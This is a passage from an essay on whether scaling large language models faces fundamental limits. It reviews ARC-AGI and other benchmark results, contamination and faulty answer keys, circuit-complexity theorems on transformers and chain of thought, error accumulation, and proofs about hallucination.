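A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of grading the answers. People run the same benchmark on each new model, which produces a series of scores that the one-off experiments above mostly can't provide. The series makes it easier to check a claim that scaling up LLMs will never give them some ability. If the claim is true, their scores on a test of that ability should stay low as they grow, apart from lucky guesses.

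How much a score means depends on who has seen the questions. Public questions are on the internet, so they may end up in the training data. The benchmark's owner keeps private questions secret, but usually has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the main benchmark in this section, calls such questions semi-private, and keeps a fully private set for contests whose entries run offline. Fresh questions are those written after the model's training ended. Private questions may be years old and may closely resemble public ones that the model has trained on.

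### What Chollet wanted to measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) used his distinction between skill and intelligence to answer the old complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a computer masters something. He argued that developers can produce skill at any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but we can't infer that about a chess program.

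Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test learning directly. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic concepts, such as objects, symmetry and small numbers. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because a program that generated them would have given developers unlimited practice puzzles. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 200 were private.

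He wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test. He also suggested that a program that scored as well as humans could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called these claims highly speculative. He acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and warned that a program might do well on the test through an unintelligent shortcut.

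Within a year, a brute-force shortcut solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. The program, which won a 2020 contest, tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Among LLMs, GPT-3 scored zero, and four years later GPT-4o scored only about 5%.

### o3 and some very small networks

In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 per puzzle, and later raised its estimate to about $200. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%. At the later estimate, that run would have cost over $30,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public training puzzles, as the rules allow.

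*ARC-AGI-3* credits this jump to reasoning at test time, and adds that the latest LLMs without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If so, the claim that more pretraining alone would not solve these puzzles has held up for more than six years. The broader claim that systems built on LLMs could not solve them has failed.

Solving ARC puzzles doesn't require a large network. ARC Prize (2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20% without any training before it saw the puzzle. These networks can do nothing else, which supports the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The objection is weaker against an LLM's score, because the same model can also write software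 and prove theorems.

ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from three companies with the same score, 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, possibly because those are ambiguous. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* still cited the "persistent difficulty" of ARC for large networks as a result predicted by its theory of their structural limits, so the high scores should count against that theory.

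### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The reasoning models of the time scored in the single digits. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle. A company called Poetiq raised that to 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, with software that made the model check and revise its answers. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

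Some of this progress probably came from practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the results, and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles will then contain few surprises for the model, even if nobody has leaked them. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colors, but its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's color code. So the model must have seen ARC data in training, although ARC Prize can't tell how much this helped. In 2019 Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practice for, and ARC-AGI-2 no longer meets that condition.

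Leaked answers are a much less likely explanation, at least for the latest contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2's fully private puzzles, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25%. The best score a year earlier was 24%. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Chen's system ran offline and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

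### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize made the private games deliberately different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. For each level, the score is roughly

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *h* is the number of moves a good human tester needed and *a* is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25%. Since ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the human number, any completed level earns at least about 4%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

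Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them could finish. The human result, which ARC Prize gives as 100%, therefore doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game.

That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied runs by the next two models. ARC Prize wrote out a strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. This comparison found three error patterns, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gave as the reason both models scored below 1%. The description of the errors may well have been right, but the errors did not last long. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead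 to genuinely better logical reasoning.

Some of the earlier failures had a simpler cause in how the model was connected to the games. In the official set-up, the model could carry forward only what it had written in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing only that connection for GPT-5.6. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other compressed the history when it grew long.

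ARC Prize now reports scores both for its standard set-up and for one that keeps the model's reasoning. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September model 62.7% and 99.9%, and Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize thinks that a true AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the scores with reasoning kept seem to be the fairer comparison with people.

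More elaborate software can also raise the score of an unchanged model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened, and used it to plan. GPT-5.6 rose from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games. However, these games are easier than the private ones, and the group reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. The gains from such software may also not carry over to other games. In an early test at ARC Prize, software of this kind raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. GPT-6's result doesn't have this weakness, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about any particular game.

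ARC Prize had predicted that even models able to finish the games would need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. However, its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game, while a human tester received about $18 per completed game.

### Is each version the same claim?

ARC-AGI-2 tested the same claim as ARC-AGI-1, with harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 also tests other abilities, such as exploring and working out the goal, so a low score on it is not evidence for the old claim about grid puzzles. Chollet would say that the claim was always more general. He wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, each new version shows that such tasks still exist.

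This is a reasonable way to look for remaining weaknesses, and ARC Prize openly calls the gap between people and AI a moving target. But low scores at launch are unsurprising, because the designers were looking for tasks that current models fail. As with the failure lists, this selection exaggerates how far behind the models are overall. The results are also interpreted unevenly, since a low score counts as evidence of a gap while a high one mainly leads to another version. ARC Prize did not change its standard afterwards, though, because it stated at the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI.

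How long each version lasts is more informative than its first score. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to 89% in 15 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to their present level in just under eight months. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to come up with new ideas, so the requirement that tasks be easy for humans may be difficult to keep.

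### Using a rule in other ways

A model might find the right grid with little understanding of the rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this with five additional tasks per puzzle. The model had to write the rule as a Python program, judge whether five more examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and find an input that would produce a given output. Five models from early 2026 solved 63–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five additional tasks on only 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%.

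These figures are based on passing five tasks in a row, a requirement that makes any unreliable solver score poorly. Beger and colleagues tested this effect with GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it repeated the five different tasks, and in 20.2% when it did the same task five times. So most of the failures on these puzzles came from inconsistency, and a smaller part came from the variety of the tasks.

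Beger and colleagues also found that when a model's program was right but another answer was wrong, the answer usually contradicted the program. This is nearly true by definition, because a wrong answer has to conflict with a correct rule. It would be more useful to know how people do on the five tasks, but the researchers confirmed only that at least one colleague could draw the correct grid for each new puzzle, and many people who can do that couldn't write the Python program. The new puzzles were also harder than the old ones, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the 1–8% isn't necessarily the best that LLMs can do. The results do show that a correct grid isn't enough to establish that a model has a reliable grasp of the rule.

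### FrontierMath and the overall trend

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and a model only has to give that answer, not prove it. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

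A rise like this looks like a sudden leap in ability, but it doesn't have to be one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows why. Epoch assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The expected score is then

1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is an S-shaped curve. The score stays near zero while the model's capability is far below the difficulty, climbs quickly as the two become similar, and levels off near 100%. Getting from 5% to 95% takes an increase in *C* of about 5.9/*α*, so a modest improvement can be enough when *α* is large. Because steady progress can leave the score flat for years and then raise it quickly, a score near zero is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last.

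On this index, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which was released two months earlier. So overall progress has been fast and has not slowed recently. The index only covers tasks that somebody has turned into a benchmark. It also doesn't show how much of the progress came from larger networks, better data, reasoning training or longer answers, because new models usually differ in several of these at once.

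### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Errors in a benchmark can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked thousands of questions from MMLU, the collection of exams used in several of the bets, and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors. If the answer key is wrong that often, even a perfect model will score only about 94%. A plateau just below that level would reflect errors in the key more than limits of LLMs.

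SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model succeeds if its solution passes a set of tests. The benchmark is called "Verified" because engineers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. Nobody can correct the scores without knowing the size of both effects.

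Private questions can raise similar doubts. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them. This became widely known only after OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI as a check. Leaks also can't explain how models have since solved open problems, because nobody knew the answers.

### What is still difficult

The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It is stricter than SWE-bench Verified because a change to a program counts as a success only if the project's maintainer would accept it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. It is too early to say much about how long the benchmark will stay difficult for new models.

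*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026.

| Benchmark | Launched | Best LLM score at or near launch | Best score by December 2026 |
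|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 95.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | 0.5% | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | Added in 2026 | 99.9% | 100% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | 49.1% | 49.1% |

GPT-6 Astra answered nearly all the Tier 4 problems but succeeded on about 21% of the freelance projects in Anthropic's comparison. Judging it by its mathematics would have greatly overestimated its value to a client who needed a video. But the best model's failure rate of 59% is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since the rate was 97.5% thirteen months earlier. If the index follows the S-shaped curve, the models made more than twice as much progress going from a 2.5% success rate to 21% as from 21% to 41.3%, even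 though both steps added about 20 percentage points.

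## Mathematical proofs of what transformers cannot do

All the tests so far involved particular models, so their results may not hold for future ones. A theorem applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including future models, whatever their size and training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for the next word in each. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. This limit doesn't apply to modern LLMs, because they predict each word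 from many more preceding words.

For any such theorem, one should therefore check whether current LLMs meet its assumptions and how long or difficult a problem must be before the limit takes effect.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer computes each new token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for each token, with all the tokens processed in parallel. This makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text. It also means that a pass can do at most a fixed number of calculations in sequence, each using the result of the one before, however long the input is.

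*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers to circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length *n* grows and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

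The main operation in a layer is attention, which takes a weighted average of up to *n* numbers. Threshold gates can add *n* numbers at constant depth if each number has only about log *n* bits. The rest of the layer also needs only constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, stacking their circuits still gives a circuit of constant depth. So a single pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰, whatever the model's parameters are.

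The assumption about precision is reasonable, because log *n* bits are enough to store a position in the input, and real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The task is to work out where ball 5 ends up after a long series of swaps among five balls, written out as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5" and so on. To know whether a light is on after somebody flips its switch many times, you only need to count the flips, and threshold gates can count them all at once. Counting doesn't work for the balls because the order of the swaps matters. For four balls or fewer there are shortcuts that fit into TC⁰, but nobody knows one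 for five.

The five-ball problem is also as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, in which the depth of a circuit may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If a constant-depth circuit could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The limit on tracking shuffles therefore depends on the conjecture that the two classes are different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

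If the conjecture is true, the limit covers some fairly ordinary tasks. Merrill and colleagues show that a model must solve the same problem to evaluate computer code, follow who holds what in a story, or track a chess game from a list of each move's start and end squares. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) includes a similar proof for tracking identical objects that change places on video.

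One of the few arguments against scaling that rest on a proof comes from Merrill and Sabharwal, who suggested that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Training at massive scale depends on parallel computation, so they saw this as a possible weakness of scaling itself.

### What more layers can do

The theorem applies only to inputs above some length, which it doesn't by itself specify. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out lengths that a transformer can handle. They studied problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking five balls is one of these, because the balls have only 120 possible arrangements. A transformer with 32 layers can solve such problems for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers for up to 440,000.

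These figures imply that every four extra layers double the input length a model can handle. Making the layers wider helps far less. At a fixed depth, the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length to keep up with growing inputs (again assuming the conjecture). So the theorem sets a limit for any given model, but a moderate increase in depth raises that limit greatly.

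However, this result shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on some of the hard problems, and the number of layers needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts. That is encouraging, but these models were trained for one task, and training on ordinary text is unlikely to make an LLM use most of its layers to track balls.

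### What written steps add

An LLM makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read what the earlier ones wrote. The 2022 theorem doesn't cover a model that uses its own output this way, as its authors pointed out. For the five balls, the model can write down the new arrangement after every swap. The next pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement, which is easy, though a thousand swaps need a thousand written arrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the calculation.

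How much this adds depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that:

- with about log *n* written steps, a transformer gains little or nothing
- with a number of steps proportional to *n*, it can solve every problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, including the shuffles
- with a number of steps that can grow as any fixed power of *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time

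The proof of the last of these has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. At every step, the transformer writes down what the machine does. The transformer has no tape, so it uses this record to determine which symbol the machine reads next. It adds up all the earlier movements to get the machine's current position, finds the machine's last visit to that position, and retrieves the symbol written then.

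The proof uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered network. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers have since shown that transformers with the usual form of attention can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many steps they can write.

Real models can't write unlimited steps because they have a maximum input length. An external memory removes this restriction by letting the system store results outside the input and fetch them later. Merrill and Sabharwal mention an earlier proof by Schuurmans, who used such a memory to simulate a Turing machine. Tools can also reduce the number of steps a model has to write. With a code interpreter, for example, a model can write a short program with a loop that the computer runs a million times. Neither addition lets the system solve problems that no computer can solve, but no one in this dispute required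 that.

This implies that a model that has to answer immediately will fail to track long enough sequences of changes. People generally used GPT-3 this way in 2020. The limit doesn't apply to reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. They still count as "pure" LLMs under Marcus's strict definition, because they need no calculator or other outside help to do this. The theory also gives a good reason why reasoning training helped so much with the planning problems and puzzles in the earlier experiments.

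However, Haotian Ye, who worked on another of these proofs, cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025) that real models won't necessarily solve a problem just because a transformer could in theory. The Tower of Hanoi failures are an example. The answer to the puzzle is a series of written steps, so the limit on a single pass doesn't explain why the models failed at about eight discs.

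### Combining two facts

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied function composition, which means applying one rule to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people and the professions of *n* women, followed by a question about the profession of John's mother. The model has to find that John's mother is Helen and then look up Helen's profession.

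They proved that a single layer can't do this reliably if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*.

*H* is the number of attention heads in a layer. Each head computes its own weighted average and produces *d* numbers of *p* bits each. The left side is roughly how much information the layer can carry from the list of professions to the place where it computes the answer. The right side is how much information is needed to describe the whole list if any of the *n* professions could go with any of the *n* women.

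The layer would need the whole list because it does all its look-ups at once. When it collects information about professions, the result that John's mother is Helen isn't available yet, so it can't pick out just the entry it needs. If it can't carry the whole list, some entries will be missing or mixed up, and the question may be about one of those.

GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with 96 heads that each produced 128 numbers. With 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16, or about 198,000 bits. The right side exceeds this only when *n* is above 14,000, which requires a prompt of more than 28,000 sentences, but GPT-3 could accept only 2,048 tokens. The theorem therefore placed no limit on even one of GPT-3's layers for any prompt it could accept.

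Just above the threshold, the guaranteed minimum error rate is also low. If *R* is the difference between the two sides, the layer must be wrong at least *R*/(3*n* log₂ *n*) of the time on random lists. This minimum is about 10% for 20,000 people and can never exceed a third.

A second layer removes the problem, because the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their bound doesn't hold for more than one layer. For deeper transformers they relied on unproved conjectures about memory, much like the conjecture about TC⁰. They showed that a transformer that doesn't write out its steps probably can't evaluate arbitrary large circuits, and they thought this explained much of the failure reported in *Faith and Fate*, such as GPT-4's trouble with multiplication. But multiplication is much easier than evaluating an arbitrary circuit.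 Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply long numbers, so these theorems don't explain why GPT-4 couldn't.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such limit for several layers that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. They showed that a transformer with *L* layers can't compose *L* functions in a certain order if *Hdp* is at most *n* raised to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ, where *n* is now the length of the prompt. With two layers, the power is 1/256. If those layers were the size of GPT-3's, the limit would apply only to prompts of more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A better proof might lower the number of tokens, but one extra layer or *L* written steps would still be enough to solve the problem.

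Quanta Magazine said this result shows that some compositional problems will always be beyond LLMs. That is true if the problems can grow without limit while the model stays the same and writes out no intermediate steps. Peng was more careful in the same article, saying that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that the difficulty returns if you scale up the problems too. The same is true of people with a pencil and a fixed amount of paper, and it doesn't suggest that any particular useful task will remain out of reach.

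### Do errors accumulate?

Another argument has nothing to do with circuits. An error at any step of a long answer may spoil the rest. As in the calculations for the Tower of Hanoi, if every step has the same independent chance *e* of an error, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that every step is correct falls to half after 69 steps. With a rate of 0.1%, it takes 693. LeCun has used this argument for years to explain why he thinks LLMs can't become reliable, although he admits that the independence of errors is a strong assumption.

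Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument doesn't set a fixed limit. The chance of success falls to half after about 0.69/*e* steps, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. If scale or better training keeps reducing *e*, the limit keeps rising. Very long tasks still require extremely low error rates. For an even chance of completing a million steps, *e* would have to be about 0.00007%.

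The definition of a step also matters. If each token is a step, most steps carry little risk, because the token only finishes a word or could be replaced by another that would do just as well. The errors that matter tend to occur at a smaller number of difficult points. They are also rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a question may get everything after that wrong.

The most important assumption is that errors are never corrected. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes before they affect anything else, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and the chance of a correct answer falls to half after 693 steps instead of 69.

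Often a model can also recover later, for example by giving up on a bad approach and returning to an earlier point. Let *r* be the chance at each step that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track. After many steps, the chance that it is on track approaches

*r*/(*r* + *e*).

If *e* is 1% and *r* is 10%, this is 91%, however long the work continues. So with any fixed chance of recovery, the chance of being on track no longer falls to zero.

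Self-correction works less well if the model can't detect its own mistakes. A model that has learned something false may repeat the error when it checks its work, so *r* could be close to zero for the errors that matter most. It may also "correct" something that was right, which raises *e*. An outside check, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, avoids much of this because it can catch errors the model would miss, though tests catch only what they cover. MAKER's voting on each move of the Tower of Hanoi was also a form of error correction.

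Majumdar's *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar but more general argument. How strongly distant parts of an output depend on each other affects how errors accumulate. In structured output such as code, where most dependencies are local, the total effect of the errors has an upper bound. For free-form text, where everything may depend on everything else, he derives a lower bound. In his theory, a verifier that periodically checks the text and repairs mistakes reduces the accumulated error, but he assumes the verifier is never wrong. Such verifiers exist for formal proofs but not for legal briefs or business plans.

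The argument from accumulating errors therefore applies to long tasks when nobody checks the work, but it gives little reason to think that LLMs can't do long tasks at all.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

When an LLM makes a false statement that sounds plausible, people call it a hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued that no LLM can be free of hallucinations. They treat an LLM as a computable function, which means a program that always finishes and gives an answer. They treat the truth as another computable function, which gives the one correct answer to every possible prompt. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it disagrees with that second function on at least one prompt.

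The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models, including every stage of their training, and a list of all possible prompts. It then defines the correct answer to the first prompt to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second prompt to differ from the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one prompt. If the correct answer to each prompt also differs from the answers of all the models earlier in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

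This proof is valid, but it would work equally well for any other computer program. Its "truth" is a function that somebody constructs to contradict the models, and it need not have anything to do with birthdays or chemistry. Infinitely many errors could also be harmless in practice. A model could get all of the infinitely many prompts longer than a billion characters wrong without any user noticing. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this point in their title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

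Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a search engine. They also note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. In practice, then, the theorem implies that no model trained only on examples can answer every computable question correctly. They also conclude that LLMs without outside aids shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it, since it doesn't show how often a model is wrong on such decisions.

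### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, have a theory that predicts how often errors occur. It predicts that a pretrained model, before any post-training, will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains no mistakes.

They compare writing true statements with the easier job of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. One can use a language model to take this test by calling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements when it writes is then at least

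2 × (its error rate on the test) − (number of valid statements)/(number of false ones) − *δ*.

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur. *δ* is usually small after pretraining, because training would otherwise have adjusted the probabilities to reduce prediction error.

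Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen them can only guess. We can use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts the model is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample of text appear exactly once, the chance that the next birthday will be a new one is also about 20%. A calibrated model will then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, which are large for small samples, from this minimum. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate would be about 18%.

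A larger network doesn't help here, because the information isn't in the training text. More text helps only if it repeats the rare facts. But Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system built from a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question they couldn't answer. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, but it makes the model less calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues define calibration.

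They think it often fails to do so because of how people grade models. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, guessing is always the best strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If *t* is 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

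These theories define hallucination differently. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala uses the source of the training text as its only standard of truth. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors.

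### Two broader claims about limits

In November 2025, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues collected several such arguments in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and concluded that scaling has five fundamental limits: hallucination, poor use of long inputs, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and trouble combining text with images. They repeat the diagonal argument and add one from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. If an LLM that had to answer yes or no each time made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that Turing proved impossible. Such an LLM must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. Again, this holds for all software, and the model could avoid the mistakes by sometimes declining to answer.

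They also claim that learning *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most *ε* requires a number of examples proportional to *m*/*ε*² times a logarithm. That seems much too high for data without errors. If the facts are equally common, a learner that only memorizes has a 99% chance of having seen all of a million facts after about 18 million examples. For an error rate of 1%, their formula requires on the order of 10,000 times as many. They are right that a model can't know arbitrary facts it has never seen, which Kalai and colleagues show more carefully.

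Their other four limits depend much more on how developers train models today. For example, they argue that models use long inputs poorly partly because they see few long texts in training, and that predicting likely text rewards plausible reasoning over correct reasoning. Both claims may well be true, but a developer can train on longer texts, or reward correct answers instead of likely ones, as reasoning training already does. These are reasons to expect difficulties with a certain training method, and the theorems about computability don't make those difficulties permanent.

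Majumdar noted in July 2026 that the inevitability proofs don't show how much failure to expect on a given task. He defined a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt can remove. If a request leaves out something that matters, such as which of two patients a doctor means, no model, however large, can recover it from the prompt. The proof uses a basic fact of information theory, that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't contain.

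The ceiling is 100% for formal proofs, arithmetic and code with a complete specification. It is lower for factual questions that lack context, where a search or a follow-up question can raise it, and for creative writing, where the right answer is partly a matter of taste. This theory therefore sets no limit on the tasks where people have most often claimed a limit exists.

The ceiling also differs from a maximum score. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers and the prompt narrows them down to two. That removes about 90% of the uncertainty, measured in bits, but the best possible model will still be right only half the time. Majumdar offers some evidence from benchmarks. Top scores in writing often cluster well below the maximum, while scores in mathematics are nearly perfect when they cluster. But scores can also cluster because several companies are at about the same stage, so this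 doesn't show that the writing scores have reached a ceiling.

| Result | Main assumptions | Practical claim that follows |
|---|---|---|
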